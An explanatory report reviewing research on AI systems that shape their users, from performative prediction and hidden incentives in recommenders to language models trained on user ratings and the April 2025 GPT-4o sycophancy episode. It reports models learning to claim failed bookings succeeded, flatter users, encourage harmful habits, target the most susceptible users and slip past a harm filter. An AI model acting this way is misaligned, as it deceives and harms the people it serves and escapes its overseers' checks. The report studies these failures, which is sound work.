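An example adapted from the paper, with an invented setting and numbers, shows what minimising this quantity can involve. An app has two equally large groups of readers. Without the app's influence, one group would click on political stories 60% of the time and the other 40%. The app predicts a click rate for each group, and people respond to what it shows them. For every 4 percentage points a prediction is above or below 50%, that group's true click rate rises or falls by 1 point.

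Retraining settles at predictions of 63.3% and 36.7%, which match how often the readers then click. But the app's squared error is lowest if it predicts 70% and 30%, which makes the true rates 65% and 35%. Those predictions are off by five points, but they score slightly better (0.230 against 0.232) because they move both groups' click rates further from 50%, where clicks are hardest to predict. The gap between those rates was originally 20 points. Ordinary retraining widens it to about 27, and a method that minimised performative risk would widen it to 30.

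Perdomo and colleagues prove that stable and lowest-risk models lie close together when the loss is well behaved and the model affects the data only weakly. That is reassuring to someone who cares only about accuracy, but neither stability nor risk measures whether the readers wanted to change.

This framework also makes the change hard to see. *Evaluating and Correcting Performative Effects of Decision Support Systems* (2024) points out that Perdomo and colleagues do not consider the case in which nobody deploys a model, so their definitions cannot express the effect of deploying one. The news app example avoided this problem by assuming that a prediction of 0 had no influence, but a real company would usually have data only from readers already using its app. Most of this work also treats the data as depending on a model's weights, although people react to its predictions. *Performative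 Prediction with Neural Networks* (2023) adjusts the definitions so that the data depend on the network's predictions instead, which seems more natural.

Perdomo and colleagues also assume that the same model always produces the same data, no matter when a company deploys it. This simplification matters more for people, because a reader who has used a news app for two years may keep some of the views it encouraged even if the company brings back the original version.

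### Some loops are useful

Krueger and colleagues use the term "auto-induced distributional shift" for any change that a system causes in its own users or data. They stress that such changes can be good. For example, if an alarm warns a driver of a crash and the driver brakes in time, the system has helped prevent the crash it predicted.

Other loops of this kind are dangerous. Krueger and colleagues cite a model that predicted a lower risk from pneumonia for asthmatic patients than for other patients. The asthmatic patients had done better because doctors had treated them more aggressively. If a hospital used the prediction to treat them less aggressively, it would remove the reason for their low risk.

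A recommender can change who its users are or what they want. An outlet that publishes inflammatory articles may attract readers with extreme views and drive moderate ones away, without changing anybody's mind. It may also make the readers who stay more interested in such articles. Both effects can make clicks easier to predict, but only the second is steering in this report's sense. Baumann (2025), in *On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning*, goes further with a taxonomy of feedback loops, meant to explain how algorithms and their surroundings interact to amplify bias over time.

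### How a training method can reveal a hidden incentive

A learner has an incentive to do something if doing it would raise its score. Krueger and colleagues call the incentive hidden if training, however long, would not lead the learner to act on it. Suppose a recommender learns only from whether the current user clicks. It might score better next month if certain users left, but its training doesn't connect today's recommendation with next month's users, so it can't learn to drive them off.

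Hiding an incentive in this way is fragile because designers may not know they are doing it. Krueger and colleagues tested whether changing the training method could make a system respond to a hidden incentive while the score stayed the same.

"Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift" describes two small "unit tests" for whether a learner will improve its score by changing what it has to predict. In one, the learner predicts two random numbers that each average zero, so the intended answer is always zero for both. However, if it predicts more than 0.5 for the first number, the second will be exactly zero next time. Predicting just over 0.5 adds about 0.25 to the average squared error now, but lets the learner remove all its error on the second number next time.

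The other test is a version of the prisoner's dilemma in which the learner plays against its own previous move.

| Reward | Defects now | Cooperates now |
|---|---|---|
| Defected last round | −0.5 | −1 |
| Cooperated last round | 0.5 | 0 |

Defecting always scores half a point more than cooperating in the present round, but it lowers the next round's score by a whole point. A learner that always defects averages −0.5, while one that always cooperates averages 0. The researchers set their learner to consider only the present reward, so it should defect, and they count defection as a pass. In this test, cooperation means giving up some score now to change the situation the learner will face later, so it is the failing result even though it sounds like the nicer behaviour.

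Ordinary training methods passed both tests. The researchers then added population-based training, which runs many learners side by side. At regular intervals, it replaces the worst-scoring fifth with copies of the best-scoring fifth and randomly adjusts the training settings of all of them. With large populations, the learners often failed. Without any learner planning ahead, a few happened to behave in ways that made their later situation easier. This raised their scores, so the selection step copied them.

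Learners sometimes failed even when selection happened after every step, so selection over a longer period was not the whole explanation. Krueger and colleagues suggest that the method was also picking up a correlation between cooperation and high reward, because a learner that cooperates now probably cooperated a moment ago, so its present reward tends to be high. They found the same problem in Q-learning, a standard technique that estimates the value of each action from experience. It used no population and gave future rewards no weight, yet in three of five runs shown in the paper it kept cooperating 80–90% of the time. Designers who set a system to ignore future rewards should therefore check that it behaves that way.

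### A simulated news feed

Krueger and colleagues next simulated a news recommender. Its simulated users came in several types, each with its own interest in each kind of article and its own loyalty to the service. At each step the program drew a user, choosing loyal types more often. The recommender put one kind of article at the top, and the user clicked on something based on their interests. A type's loyalty rose if it liked the top article and fell if it disliked it. Seeing a topic at the top always increased interest in it. The researchers based that rule on the illusory truth effect, in which people find a false story more accurate if they have seen it before.

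Researchers compared recommenders with and without population-based training, using 20 learners, selection by accuracy every ten steps, and 20 trials. With population-based training, accuracy rose faster, but the mix of users also changed faster, and their interests changed faster and further. After a few hundred steps, the audience had typically shrunk to a single type of user.

Better recommenders might change their users more, so the researchers also compared systems at equal accuracy. Above about 60% accuracy, the systems with population-based training changed users more than the others did. Below that level they changed users less, perhaps because only fairly strong learners could benefit from changing them.

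The simulated users changed because the researchers wrote rules that made them change, so the experiment is no evidence about real readers. It does show that two teams using the same score and the same kind of model could affect their users quite differently, just because they trained the model differently.

The researchers' remedy, context swapping, moves each learner to a different copy of the environment at every step. A learner that makes its surroundings easier to predict then leaves the benefit to whichever learner comes next, so selection no longer favours it. Context swapping reduced bad behaviour in the unit tests to nearly the level of ordinary training, although one combination of a small population and very frequent selection still produced up to 20% cooperation. It did not work well in the news simulation, and the researchers concluded that recommenders need other remedies. The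 method also assumes that the copies do not affect one another, which would not be true of a real social network, because people in different copies would still talk.

### Bob and the conspiracy theories

Unlike accuracy, approval is an unstable measure, because users may come to approve of different things. Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024) modelled this problem mathematically in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*.

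They start from the Markov decision process, the standard description of a task in reinforcement learning. It consists of a set of states S, a set of actions A, a transition rule T for how actions change the state, and a reward function R. The system looks for a policy, a way of choosing actions, that earns the highest total reward over a number of steps called the horizon. Carroll and colleagues add a set Θ of "cognitive states", which include anything about a person that affects how he or she judges the system, such as preferences, beliefs and moods. Their dynamic-reward Markov decision process is

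M = (S, Θ, A, T, R_θ)

There is now a separate reward function R_θ for each cognitive state θ, and an action can change θ as well as the outside world. To train a system, somebody has to decide which θ should judge each step. The obvious choice is the person at that moment:

total reward = R_θ₀ + R_θ₁ + … + R_θ_H₋₁

where H is the horizon and each term scores one step. Carroll and colleagues call this real-time reward. They argue that recommenders trained by reinforcement learning come closest to it, because each click expresses what the user wants at the time of the click.

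The paper's main example is about a man called Bob, who dislikes conspiracy theories. At each step, the system can either show him some or do nothing. Showing them to the original Bob scores −100 but turns him into a conspiracy theorist, who then gives each further exposure +100. Doing nothing with the original Bob scores 10 a step, going by the values in a mathematically identical example in the paper. Once he is a conspiracy theorist, doing nothing scores −100 and returns him to his original state.

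| Horizon | Always show conspiracies | Always do nothing |
|---|---|---|
| 1 step | −100 | 10 |
| 2 steps | 0 | 20 |
| 3 steps | 100 | 30 |
| 10 steps | 800 | 100 |

For any planning horizon longer than two steps, the system's best policy is to turn Bob into a conspiracy theorist. This doesn't require a specific goal of changing his beliefs, because his reactions are part of the system's environment and changing them leads to higher reward. Kasirzadeh and Evans, whom Carroll and colleagues cite for the same point, call this user tampering.

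One might object that the outcome depends on arbitrary numbers. If Bob hates the idea of becoming a conspiracy theorist, perhaps he should score it at −10,000. Carroll and colleagues reply that the converted Bob could raise his score too, and the two could keep responding with larger numbers indefinitely. Adding up their scores also assumes that a point from one Bob is worth the same as a point from the other, which is debatable. The example shows that maximising a person's approval at every moment can lead to a result he would have rejected at the start, though I would not read it as an estimate.

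### Holding people to their first preferences

A developer might make the system safer by learning the original Bob's preferences once and training it to satisfy those at every step, whatever he comes to want later. This works if the system meets him before he believes in conspiracies, because the best policy is then to leave him alone.

If a user already believes certain claims when a system learns his preferences, the system's best policy is to keep showing him those claims. If he loses interest on his own, the system would score higher by drawing him back in. Carroll and colleagues call this reward lock-in. They also imagine a therapy chatbot that learns the preferences of a man who endorses unhealthy patterns of thought. The chatbot may go on encouraging those patterns, even though he would otherwise have come to question them. Relearning a user's preferences every few months may not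 solve the problem, because a user who is locked in may express the same preferences again.

A system that judges outcomes by a user's original preferences may still change those preferences. In another example, which Carroll and colleagues adapt from the philosopher Derek Parfit, a man's greatest ambition is to be a poet, and an assistant could motivate him to become one. Once he is a poet, he hates it. Judged by his original ambition, the assistant's best policy is to get him into poetry and keep encouraging him, although he would now rate every further day at −10.

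### Looking less far ahead

A short planning horizon prevents influence in some cases. Bob, for example, is safe if the system plans only one or two steps ahead. A system trained over three steps cannot learn a form of influence that takes ten, and even when it could carry out the influence, it may not have time to make up the reward it gives up to do so. Carroll and colleagues prove a partial converse for a simple class of cases, in which a person can change once and cannot change back. If the change allows a higher long-run average reward than the system could earn without it, every optimal policy will bring the change about when the horizon is long enough.

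But a system with a short horizon also doesn't account for the later downsides of influence. Clickbait gets a click today but makes readers more cynical about future recommendations, so they click less. A system that optimises only for the next click will choose clickbait every time, while one with a longer horizon may learn to avoid it. According to Carroll and colleagues, this was one of YouTube's reasons for exploring longer horizons.

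Researchers have disagreed about whether short horizons are safer, partly because they define "incentive" differently. Krueger and colleagues reason that a truly short-sighted learner gains nothing from changing its users, because any benefit comes later. Carroll and colleagues say a system has an incentive to change people whenever every best policy changes them compared with doing nothing, even if the change is a side effect. The broader definition seems more useful for judging a product, because clickbait makes its reader cynical whether or not the change is a side effect.

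### Do real recommenders plan to change people?

Much of this may not apply to the feeds people use. Many recommenders choose each item for the click or viewing time it is likely to get now. Such a system has no obvious way to trade a lower score today for a more predictable user next month, and a simulation in which planning ahead raises the score does not show that commercial feeds plan ahead. Krueger and colleagues worked with simulated users, while Carroll and colleagues used small invented examples and left tests with real human data to later research. So I don't think either paper supports the claim that ordinary recommenders deliberately reshape their users.

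However, a company can select for the same effect without a model that plans. Suppose it tries 40 small changes to its feed and keeps those that increase the number of users who are still there after six months. Each change affects that number by making the feed better or worse at giving people what they already want, and by making people easier or harder to satisfy, for instance by narrowing their interests. Say that each effect is equally likely to add or subtract one unit, independently of the other. On average, the company will keep ten of the 40 changes, and both effects will be positive in all ten. These changes improve the feed, but they also make users easier to satisfy, even though no one was looking for changes that do that.

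This extends Krueger and colleagues' result to product decisions, and the analogy has limits. Their method made many selections among many learners, whereas a company tests fewer versions, gets very noisy results, and has staff who can look at a version before keeping it. Long-term retention also penalises clickbait and anything else that users come to resent, so it is often a better measure than clicks. But it does not distinguish users who stay because the product is good from those who stay because the product has changed what they want. A six-month test would reward that second effect, most of which a short test would miss.

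Some developers also train systems directly for long-term results. Carroll and colleagues cite work on using reinforcement learning to increase retention in a "billion scale" short-video recommender. Such a system is more likely to behave as in their examples than a feed that predicts the next click. Researchers have separately used field experiments to study whether feeds actually change people's views.

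### Which influence is legitimate?

Even a company that wanted to avoid bad influence would have to say what it was aiming for. Carroll and colleagues describe Alice, who asks her AI assistant to help her eat healthily and to refuse any future request for unhealthy food. Later she tells it to ignore this and order fast food. The assistant can respect her earlier decision or her present one, and it is not clear which deserves more weight.

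Carroll and colleagues compare eight ways of choosing whose judgement counts.

| Notion of alignment | Who judges the system | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | The person at each moment | Can reward turning Bob into a conspiracy theorist |
| Final reward | The person at the end | Can reward manipulation even over a single step |
| Initial reward | The person at the start | Lock-in, or the unhappy poet |
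| Natural shifts reward | The person as he or she would have been without the system | Still produces the unhappy poet, and gives up on helping people grow in ways they would not have managed alone |
| Constrained real-time reward | The person at each moment, but the system may not alter how he or she would have changed anyway | In most of the examples, permits only doing nothing |
| Myopic reward | The person now, looking one step ahead | Clickbait, and a less capable system |
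| Privileged reward | One version of the person that the designer considers correct | Somebody has to choose that version, and the system may still push the person away from it |
| ParetoUD | Every version of the person the system could bring about | Often permits only doing nothing |

Final reward is close to how developers usually train language models on people's ratings, because raters judge a reply after reading it, when it may already have flattered or persuaded them.

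ParetoUD is Carroll and colleagues' own proposal. The letters stand for unambiguous desirability, which means that a policy π must satisfy

EU_θ(π) ≥ EU_θ(doing nothing) for every θ in Θ

where EU_θ is the total reward that a person in state θ would expect from the policy. Every version of the person must find the system at least as good as no system. Among the policies that pass, the designer then chooses one that nobody could improve for one version without making it worse for another. A language tutor might pass easily, if its pupils are glad of the lessons both before and after they take them. In Bob's case, the original Bob objects to any exposure, so the system may only do nothing. Carroll and colleagues suggest that if no helpful action passes the test, the developers should consider whether to build the system at all.

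The table's counterexamples show that each of the eight options can fail, but not how often each would fail in practice or that a good ninth option is impossible. Another of Carroll and colleagues' examples gives a deeper reason to doubt that a formula will settle the matter. Diana is tired and scrolling on her sofa, and she doesn't want her AI personal trainer to nudge her to exercise. Once she has exercised, she feels energetic and is in favour of nudges, including the ones she got when she was tired.

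Diana's case has exactly the same numbers as Bob's. Many people would say that the trainer should nudge her and the recommender should leave Bob alone, but no rule based only on the rewards and transitions can recommend both. A designer could add more information, such as whether the system lied or whether the person had agreed to it in advance. Krueger and colleagues hint at what might matter when they say they would not want to prevent people from changing their minds because of good arguments or evidence. But this information is hard to collect for every case, and a general-purpose assistant will meet a great many cases. Carroll and colleagues take some comfort that people regularly help one another in acceptable ways without a theory of whose preferences count.

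Comparing a system to doing nothing is also difficult in practice. A trainer can stay silent, but a feed has to show its posts in some order, and any order may influence the reader. In the clickbait example, Carroll and colleagues treat showing ordinary news as doing nothing, and they admit that this choice is somewhat arbitrary. A company that used a chronological feed as its baseline instead could judge the same recommender differently.

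## What happens when language models are trained on their users' approval

Chatbots often show a thumbs-up and a thumbs-down button beside each reply. Developers have mostly trained language models on the judgements of paid annotators, but interest in training them on ordinary users' ratings is growing. *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) gives three reasons for this interest. The ratings are free, so a company can keep training for as long as people use the product. Satisfied users come back, so higher ratings are good for business. And a model that learns from its users can adapt its language and content to each of them.

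People often press thumbs-down because a reply was wrong or useless, so their ratings are informative. But they can also give a thumbs-up to flattery or a convenient falsehood.

### One round of training

A developer who trains on users' ratings repeats four steps.

1. People talk to the current model, and some of them rate its replies.
2. The developer picks out the replies with especially good or bad ratings.
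3. The developer adjusts the model's weights, so that replies like the well-rated ones become more likely and replies like the badly rated ones less likely.
4. The developer releases the adjusted model, and its conversations supply the next batch of ratings.

Most preference training requires someone to choose the better of two replies to the same message. Users rarely do this, so Williams and colleagues used Kahneman-Tversky Optimization, a method that learns from single replies marked good or bad. In place of real users, they used a second language model, which also rated each reply from 1 to 10. In most runs, they sampled 160 conversations per environment at a time. They treated the best-rated sixteenth as thumbs-ups and the worst-rated sixteenth as thumbs-downs, then trained the model on both. They repeated this process with each updated model until the ratings stopped rising.

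No one in this cycle checks why a user liked a reply. If the best-rated replies in one batch are slightly more indulgent than the rest, the next model will be slightly more indulgent, and the following round starts from that model.

### What the models learned

The researchers started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small open model that Meta had trained to behave safely. They tested it in four settings and had another model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, write roughly 128,000 opening situations.

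| Setting | The simulated user | What the model learned to do |
|---|---|---|
| Therapy talk | Wants to go on drinking, gambling, stealing or similar, and likes replies that support this | Encourage the habit and leave out its consequences |
| Booking | Wants a ticket, room or table, cannot see that the booking tool has failed, and dislikes hearing about errors | Claim that the booking succeeded, ignore the failure, or talk the user out of booking |
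| Advice on actions | Is unsure whether to try something harmful, such as smoking, and enjoys it if he or she does | Play down the risks, so that far more users go ahead |
| Politics | Asks a question that reveals a political opinion | Agree strongly, however extreme the opinion |

Before this training, the model already tended to agree with people about politics and gave some bad advice about what to do, but otherwise it behaved well. Harmful replies appeared within a few rounds of training and became more extreme. This surprised the researchers, because the method can only reinforce replies the model happens to produce, and the model's safety training discouraged most of what the users rewarded. Small differences between acceptable replies were apparently enough to start the shift towards harmful ones.

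In one therapy conversation, a pharmacist with a gambling habit says she is thinking of taking medication from work and selling it to pay for lottery tickets. The trained model calls her plan clever, tells her she is only borrowing, and advises her to watch the inventory closely.

The booking result is worrying for a different reason. The therapy result depends on users who like bad advice, but even a sensible person would give a good rating to a booking confirmation they can't check, because they rate it before they reach the airport.

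Williams and colleagues call all this feedback gaming, and distinguish it from lastingly changing what people want. The therapy model mostly exploits a wish its user already has. The advice model comes closer to steering its users, because they were undecided and its replies swayed them. Neither model needed a long planning horizon, since the conversations lasted only one or two turns. The researchers also tried horizons of up to ten steps, but training became too unstable for harmful behaviour to increase much further.

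### When only a few users are susceptible

In those experiments, every simulated user gave ratings that a model could exploit. That is implausible for therapy talk, where many people would rate an unwelcome truth highly, so the researchers divided the users into two groups. A note about each user's background, like the memory some assistants keep, implied either that the person was gullible and dependent on the chatbot or that they made independent decisions. Even when only 2% of users were susceptible, the model learned to encourage harmful habits in that group while giving everyone else appropriate advice.

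Some invented ratings for 100 users show why training favours this.

| The model's approach | 98 independent users | 2 susceptible users | Total rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sensible advice for everyone | 8 each | 4 each | 792 |
| Encouragement for everyone | 3 each | 10 each | 314 |
| Encouragement for the susceptible only | 8 each | 10 each | 804 |

Targeting produces the highest total if the model can distinguish the groups. It raises the average rating only from 7.92 to 8.04, which is unlikely to make a company suspicious.

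The model learned to target susceptible users even when its notes didn't call them "gullible". In a variant where half the users were susceptible and the notes differed only in the person's favourite colour, it learned to target people who liked red, and did so faster than with the original notes. Williams and colleagues suspect that describing someone as gullible makes a safety-trained model more careful at first. In another variant, both groups began with identical messages, so the model could only distinguish them by how they talked. It then gave harmful replies in 75% of conversations with susceptible users and 20% of those with the others.

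Paid annotators can also reward a misleading reply, but the model usually has no information about them. It can learn tricks that work on the average annotator, whereas a user's messages and stored profile help it find what works on that person.

### Two attempts to prevent it

The researchers first tried mixing ordinary safety data into every round of training. This did little to reduce the harmful behaviour, even when safety data made up as much as 75% of the data.

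They then had another model, GPT-4o-mini, read the conversations and veto harmful ones before training. They tried a general instruction, a list of principles, a five-point scale of harm, and a version that used the vetoed replies as examples of what to avoid. Filtering often helped, but no version was clearly the best. In the booking setting, the trained model stopped claiming that failed bookings had succeeded but began to discourage people from booking, for instance by asking whether they really wanted to visit New York in such weather. The filter missed much of this subtler behaviour, even though the researchers had explicitly told it that users could not see the tool's errors and that hiding one was deceptive.

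In therapy talk and politics, the filter removed most of the blatant cases, but the model still produced them because it had learned from borderline conversations that the filter classified as harmless. A filter that checks conversations one at a time can apparently pass each one and still let through a consistent lean towards indulgence across them.

Williams and colleagues found that training a model on exploitable ratings often barely changed its scores on three standard tests. Two of the tests measure sycophancy, a model's tendency to agree with or flatter users at the expense of accuracy or good advice. One adds a user's guess to a quiz question, and the other asks for comments on a poem, an argument or a piece of mathematics that the user claims to like or to have written. The third test measures how often a model completes sentences with toxic language. When only 2% of users were susceptible,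 the scores did not differ from the original model's. Adding safety data improved the scores but did not make the therapy model less harmful.

The researchers also asked a trained model to write out its reasoning before replying. The model almost always justified harmful advice as good for the user. For a man three days off methamphetamine, it reasoned that a small dose would help him stay alert and keep his job. When the same man was described as more independent, it planned to warn him about relapsing. This is weak evidence that the model had anything like a plan to manipulate, because the researchers used an extreme prompt to get detailed reasons, and such reasoning may not reflect how a model arrives at a reply.

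### From simulated users to real ones

These results show that such training can produce harmful behaviour, but they can't establish how often it does. Another small language model supplied most of the approval. The researchers chose settings likely to expose the problem, with a booking tool that always fails and harmful choices that always turn out pleasantly. They found the same pattern in a second family of models, Gemma-2, but its largest version had only 27 billion weights, and commercial models are probably much bigger.

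For the 2% result to carry over to real users, only a few of them need to reward bad advice as the simulated users did, provided the model can recognise them. However, real ratings are sparser and noisier than a simulated score, and a company would normally combine them with other training signals. Both differences would make it harder for the model to learn from so small a group.

*Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (2025) reports a test with real users, who could leave a "Love" reaction on a chatbot's messages. The researchers trained one version of the model moderately and another aggressively to earn these reactions, then randomly assigned users to one of these or the original. Love reactions rose by 9.7% with the moderate version and 28% with the aggressive one. The training mainly affected the model's personality, but the aggressive version also began ending conversations unnecessarily,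 perhaps because people react warmly to a friendly goodbye. This fault was much milder than those in the simulations, but it also came from optimizing too hard for approval.

Williams and colleagues note that the best-known cases of chatbots encouraging vulnerable people to do serious harm, including Jaswant Singh Chail's conversations on Replika, happened on some of the few platforms publicly known to optimise for users' reactions. This is suggestive at most, because companion apps may attract more vulnerable people, and the source cited for Replika's methods is a 2024 interview, almost three years after Chail used the app.

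### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

The clearest example from a major product is the update to ChatGPT's GPT-4o model that OpenAI released on 24 and 25 April 2025. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. *The User Is Always… a Genius!* repeats an example from Bloomberg in which someone pretending to have an eating disorder asked ChatGPT for affirmations celebrating hunger and received them. By OpenAI's count, about 500 million people used ChatGPT each week at the time.

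OpenAI trains its models by reinforcement learning, in which a model tries out replies and training makes the higher-scoring ones more likely. The score combines several signals, such as whether a reply is correct, helpful and safe, and whether users like it. The April update added a signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and also included fresher data and changes to memory. Each change had looked beneficial on its own, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

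An example with invented numbers shows how training on users' ratings could favour flattery. Suppose an honest reply scores 8 on the main signal and 5 on users' ratings, while a flattering reply scores 6 and 9. If the main signal has 80% of the weight, the honest reply wins by 7.4 to 6.6. If its share falls to 60%, the flattering reply wins by 7.2 to 6.8, even though nobody has decided to reward flattery and the developer still gives most of the weight to the better signal.

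OpenAI called its explanation an early assessment. Neither of its accounts describes a test that removed only the ratings signal from the update, so it is uncertain how much the ratings contributed to the sycophancy. The company also said that memory sometimes made the sycophancy worse, but that it had no evidence of a general effect.

Before the release, OpenAI's offline tests, which run a model on prepared questions, generally looked good, and a small trial suggested that users liked the new version. Some expert testers thought its behaviour was slightly off, but they were more concerned about tone and style and did not explicitly report sycophancy. OpenAI had discussed the risk of sycophancy for some time but had no release test for it. The company gave the test and trial results more weight than the testers' impressions and released the model, a decision it later described as wrong.

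By Sunday 27 April the problem was clear. OpenAI changed ChatGPT's standing instructions that night to limit the damage and began restoring the previous model on Monday, which took about 24 hours. The episode lasted less than a week. Flattery aimed at everyone is easy to notice and complain about. If the update had flattered only a small group of susceptible users, as in the simulations, the problem might have lasted much longer.

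In its first account, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI said it had focused too much on short-term feedback. It promised to give heavy weight to long-term satisfaction, let more people test models before release, and offer users more personalisation and a choice of personalities. In the longer account, published on 2 May, it said it would include sycophancy tests in its release process and block a launch over bad behaviour even when user trials looked good. It also promised to offer an optional early testing phase, give more weight to hands-on testing, and announce even subtle updates.

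OpenAI did not promise to stop training on ratings. Long-term satisfaction has the same weakness as long-term retention, because a model can raise it by changing what satisfies people. Later measurements suggest that the promised personalisation may bring its own problems.

### Where sycophancy comes from

Users' ratings are probably not the only cause of sycophancy. Some studies have found it in base models, which have been trained only to continue text and not to act as assistants, while others have found little. Yao, Parihar and colleagues (2026) argue in *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* that these studies disagree partly because they count how often a model changes its answer. That count depends both on how strongly a user's claim affects the model and on how firmly the model held its answer beforehand.

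To separate the two, they gave models multiple-choice questions with and without a claim such as "I think the answer is B", and calculated

gap = log p(the model's own answer) − log p(the answer the user suggests)

push = gap without the claim − gap with the claim

where p is the probability the model gives an answer. Suppose a model gives the right answer 80% and a wrong one 10%, and a user's claim changes these to 50% and 40%. The gap shrinks from 2.08 to 0.22, so the push is 1.86, but the model's answer stays the same. A less certain model that started at 50% and 30% has a gap of only 0.51 and would switch under the same push. Counting changed answers would make the second model look more sycophantic, even though the claim affected both equally.

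Yao and colleagues tested 13 versions of open models from five families, at different stages of training. Every base model already moved towards claims in the prompt, and moved further when the claim came from a professor than from an unreliable person. Some of this is reasonable, because a professor's opinion is evidence. But when the user replied "Are you sure? I don't think that's right", base models largely kept their answers, while every version with further training gave up correct answers more often than its base model. If the objection named another answer, most of these later versions abandoned firmly held answers about as readily as loosely held ones, which looks more like compliance than reconsideration.

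Some of these later versions had learned only from example replies and had not yet had preference training. So a model can learn to back down without anyone rewarding it for pleasing people. But these were all fairly small models answering multiple-choice questions, and praise for a bad life decision may have other causes.

People also favour agreeable replies less consistently than the GPT-4o episode might suggest. In *From Preference Data to Personalization*, Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026) checked whether people prefer the more agreeable reply in three public collections of human judgements. These were HH-RLHF, in which crowdworkers chose the more helpful of two replies; Chatbot Arena, which collects votes from users of a public website; and Community Alignment, which gathered judgements from annotators in five countries.

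| Dataset | Preferred reply is more agreeable | Equally agreeable | Less agreeable |
|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | 35.5% | 39.6% | 24.9% |
| Chatbot Arena | 28.4% | 51.8% | 19.8% |
| Community Alignment | 15.8% | 69.8% | 14.3% |

The preference for agreement is weak overall, and much of it is harmless because the user was right. But some cases are worrying. When users made invalid claims about morals or relationships, the more agreeable reply had an advantage of 23.4 percentage points in Chatbot Arena, against 3.4 in HH-RLHF and −2.3 in Community Alignment. Chatbot Arena is the most similar of the three to a thumbs-up button, because its voters judge replies to their own messages. A company could therefore find little bias in its ratings as a whole and still teach a model to side with people who are in the wrong.

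Using language models as judges in place of people can also introduce sycophancy. Bhattacharjee and colleagues had a model write grading instructions for values such as supportiveness and social harmony. The instructions for social harmony rewarded replies that avoided contentious corrections, even when the user was factually wrong. The researchers then trained copies of a small model, Llama 3.2 3B, with judges that either emphasised each value or favoured its opposite. Models trained to emphasise the values agreed inappropriately in 39.9% of replies, compared with 36.9% for those trained on the opposites. The gap is modest, and the researchers had picked 20 values likely to produce one. Twenty values chosen at random had effects in both directions.

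### How common it is

Estimates of how often models are sycophantic depend heavily on what researchers count. *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (2026) cites a 2025 study by Fanous and others that found sycophantic behaviour in 58.2% of medical and mathematical cases. After the user disagreed, models changed a correct answer to an incorrect one in only 14.7% of cases.

Bhattacharjee and colleagues count agreement as sycophancy only when the model should have corrected, qualified or resisted what the user said. They sent 14 models 3,298 messages designed to invite such agreement. When the models had no information about the user, their rates of sycophancy ranged from 0.18% to 47.88%. The worst models' level of sycophancy is evidently avoidable, at least on this test. On average, models agreed inappropriately with 34.2% of messages from users who seemed unwilling to hear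 disagreement, and with 14.0% from those who seemed most open to it.

Adding a one-paragraph profile of the user just before the message increased inappropriate agreement in all 14 models, by 7 percentage points on average. The increase was 0.3 points for Claude 4.6 Opus and 21.4 for GPT-4o Mini. A profile of someone else made little difference, so the models were responding to the match between the person and the message. This is relevant to OpenAI's promise of more personalisation, because an assistant that remembers its user has this kind of information.

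The researchers invented the users and wrote the messages to provoke sycophancy, so these percentages do not measure how common it is in everyday conversations. Another language model graded the replies, and its grades matched human judgements in about 92% of the examples checked. The newest models tested date from early 2026, so the test provides little evidence about models released since.

A model's apparent politics may also depend on who seems to be asking. Standard questionnaires usually place leading models on the left. Törnberg and Schimmel (2026), in *Political Bias Audits of LLMs Capture Sycophancy to the Inferred Auditor*, link this result to sycophancy and argue that the models adapt their answers to the sort of person likely to be giving the test.

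### When different audiences train different models

If Democrats and Republicans choose different chatbots, the companies will collect ratings from users with different politics. *Political Sorting Can Drive AI Models Apart Through User Feedback* (Törnberg, Heseltine and colleagues, 2026) examines whether this could make the chatbots diverge.

In an earlier experiment, 1,884 Americans compared the output of four AI systems and then chose one to use. Republicans were more likely than Democrats to choose Grok, and Democrats were more likely to choose Claude. The gap between the parties was 10.3 percentage points in the first task and 19.9 points in a later task that paid people for accurate answers. Participants returned to a model they had previously preferred 71% of the time, although they may simply have thought it was better.

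Törnberg and colleagues trained two copies of each of three language models on the ratings of synthetic users, 90% of whom were Democrats for one copy and 90% Republicans for the other. The model wrote eight replies to each of 500 survey questions, and each synthetic user preferred the answer most popular in their party. On 160 new questions that widely divided the parties, the two copies chose different answers 40.9% of the time for Qwen2.5-1.5B, 20.6% for GPT-OSS-20B and 12.1% for Mistral-7B, averaged over five runs each. In every run, the copy trained on mostly Democratic users gave answers that were, on average, more popular with Democrats.

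When the researchers left every question on a subject such as foreign policy out of Qwen's training and tested the copies only on that subject, the copies' answers still disagreed on about 40% of questions, averaged over four subjects. The difference carried over to omitted subjects less consistently in the other models, so the ratings did not give every model a coherent ideology.

The 90/10 split is a stress test, far more extreme than the sorting in the human experiment. Each party's synthetic users also all ranked the answers the same way, unlike real Democrats and Republicans. With gentler training, the Qwen copies disagreed on only 3.1% of questions and the Mistral copies on 3.8%. The main experiment had no pairs of copies trained on the same audience, so some of the disagreement may be chance, and its consistent political direction is better evidence than the percentages.

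A developer could prevent some of this divergence by pooling ratings from both audiences. The researchers tested this on an even smaller model, Qwen2.5-0.5B, by replacing some of each copy's ratings with ratings from the general population.

| Share of ratings from the general population | Questions on which the copies disagreed |
|---|---|
| 0% | 31.9% |
| 25% | 21.3% |
| 50% | 16.9% |
| 75% | 10.0% |
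| 100% | 3.8% |

Each result comes from a single run. A related test with the same model, the same settings and no pooling gave 26.9%, compared with 31.9% here, so chance alone can apparently shift a result by about five points. The smaller steps in the table are therefore unreliable, but the overall fall is much too large to dismiss as chance.

Pooling ratings within one company would not help much if Democrats and Republicans used different companies' products. A single model trained on everybody's ratings could also divide its users by telling Democrats and Republicans what they each want to hear. In an exploratory test, the researchers trained models on balanced ratings that included each user's party. Mistral then gave Democrats and Republicans different answers to roughly a fifth of new questions, while Qwen did so for only 3–4%.

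Törnberg and colleagues also simulated what might happen if choosing and training went on repeatedly. Their simulation has 5,000 users and four models, each with a position from −1 (left) to 1 (right). At every step, users tend to choose a model close to their own position, and each model then moves according to

new position = z + η(f − z) − λz

where z is the model's present position and f is the average feedback from its users, which reflects their politics. The number η measures how strongly the model responds to that feedback, and λ measures how strongly the developer pulls it back towards neutral.

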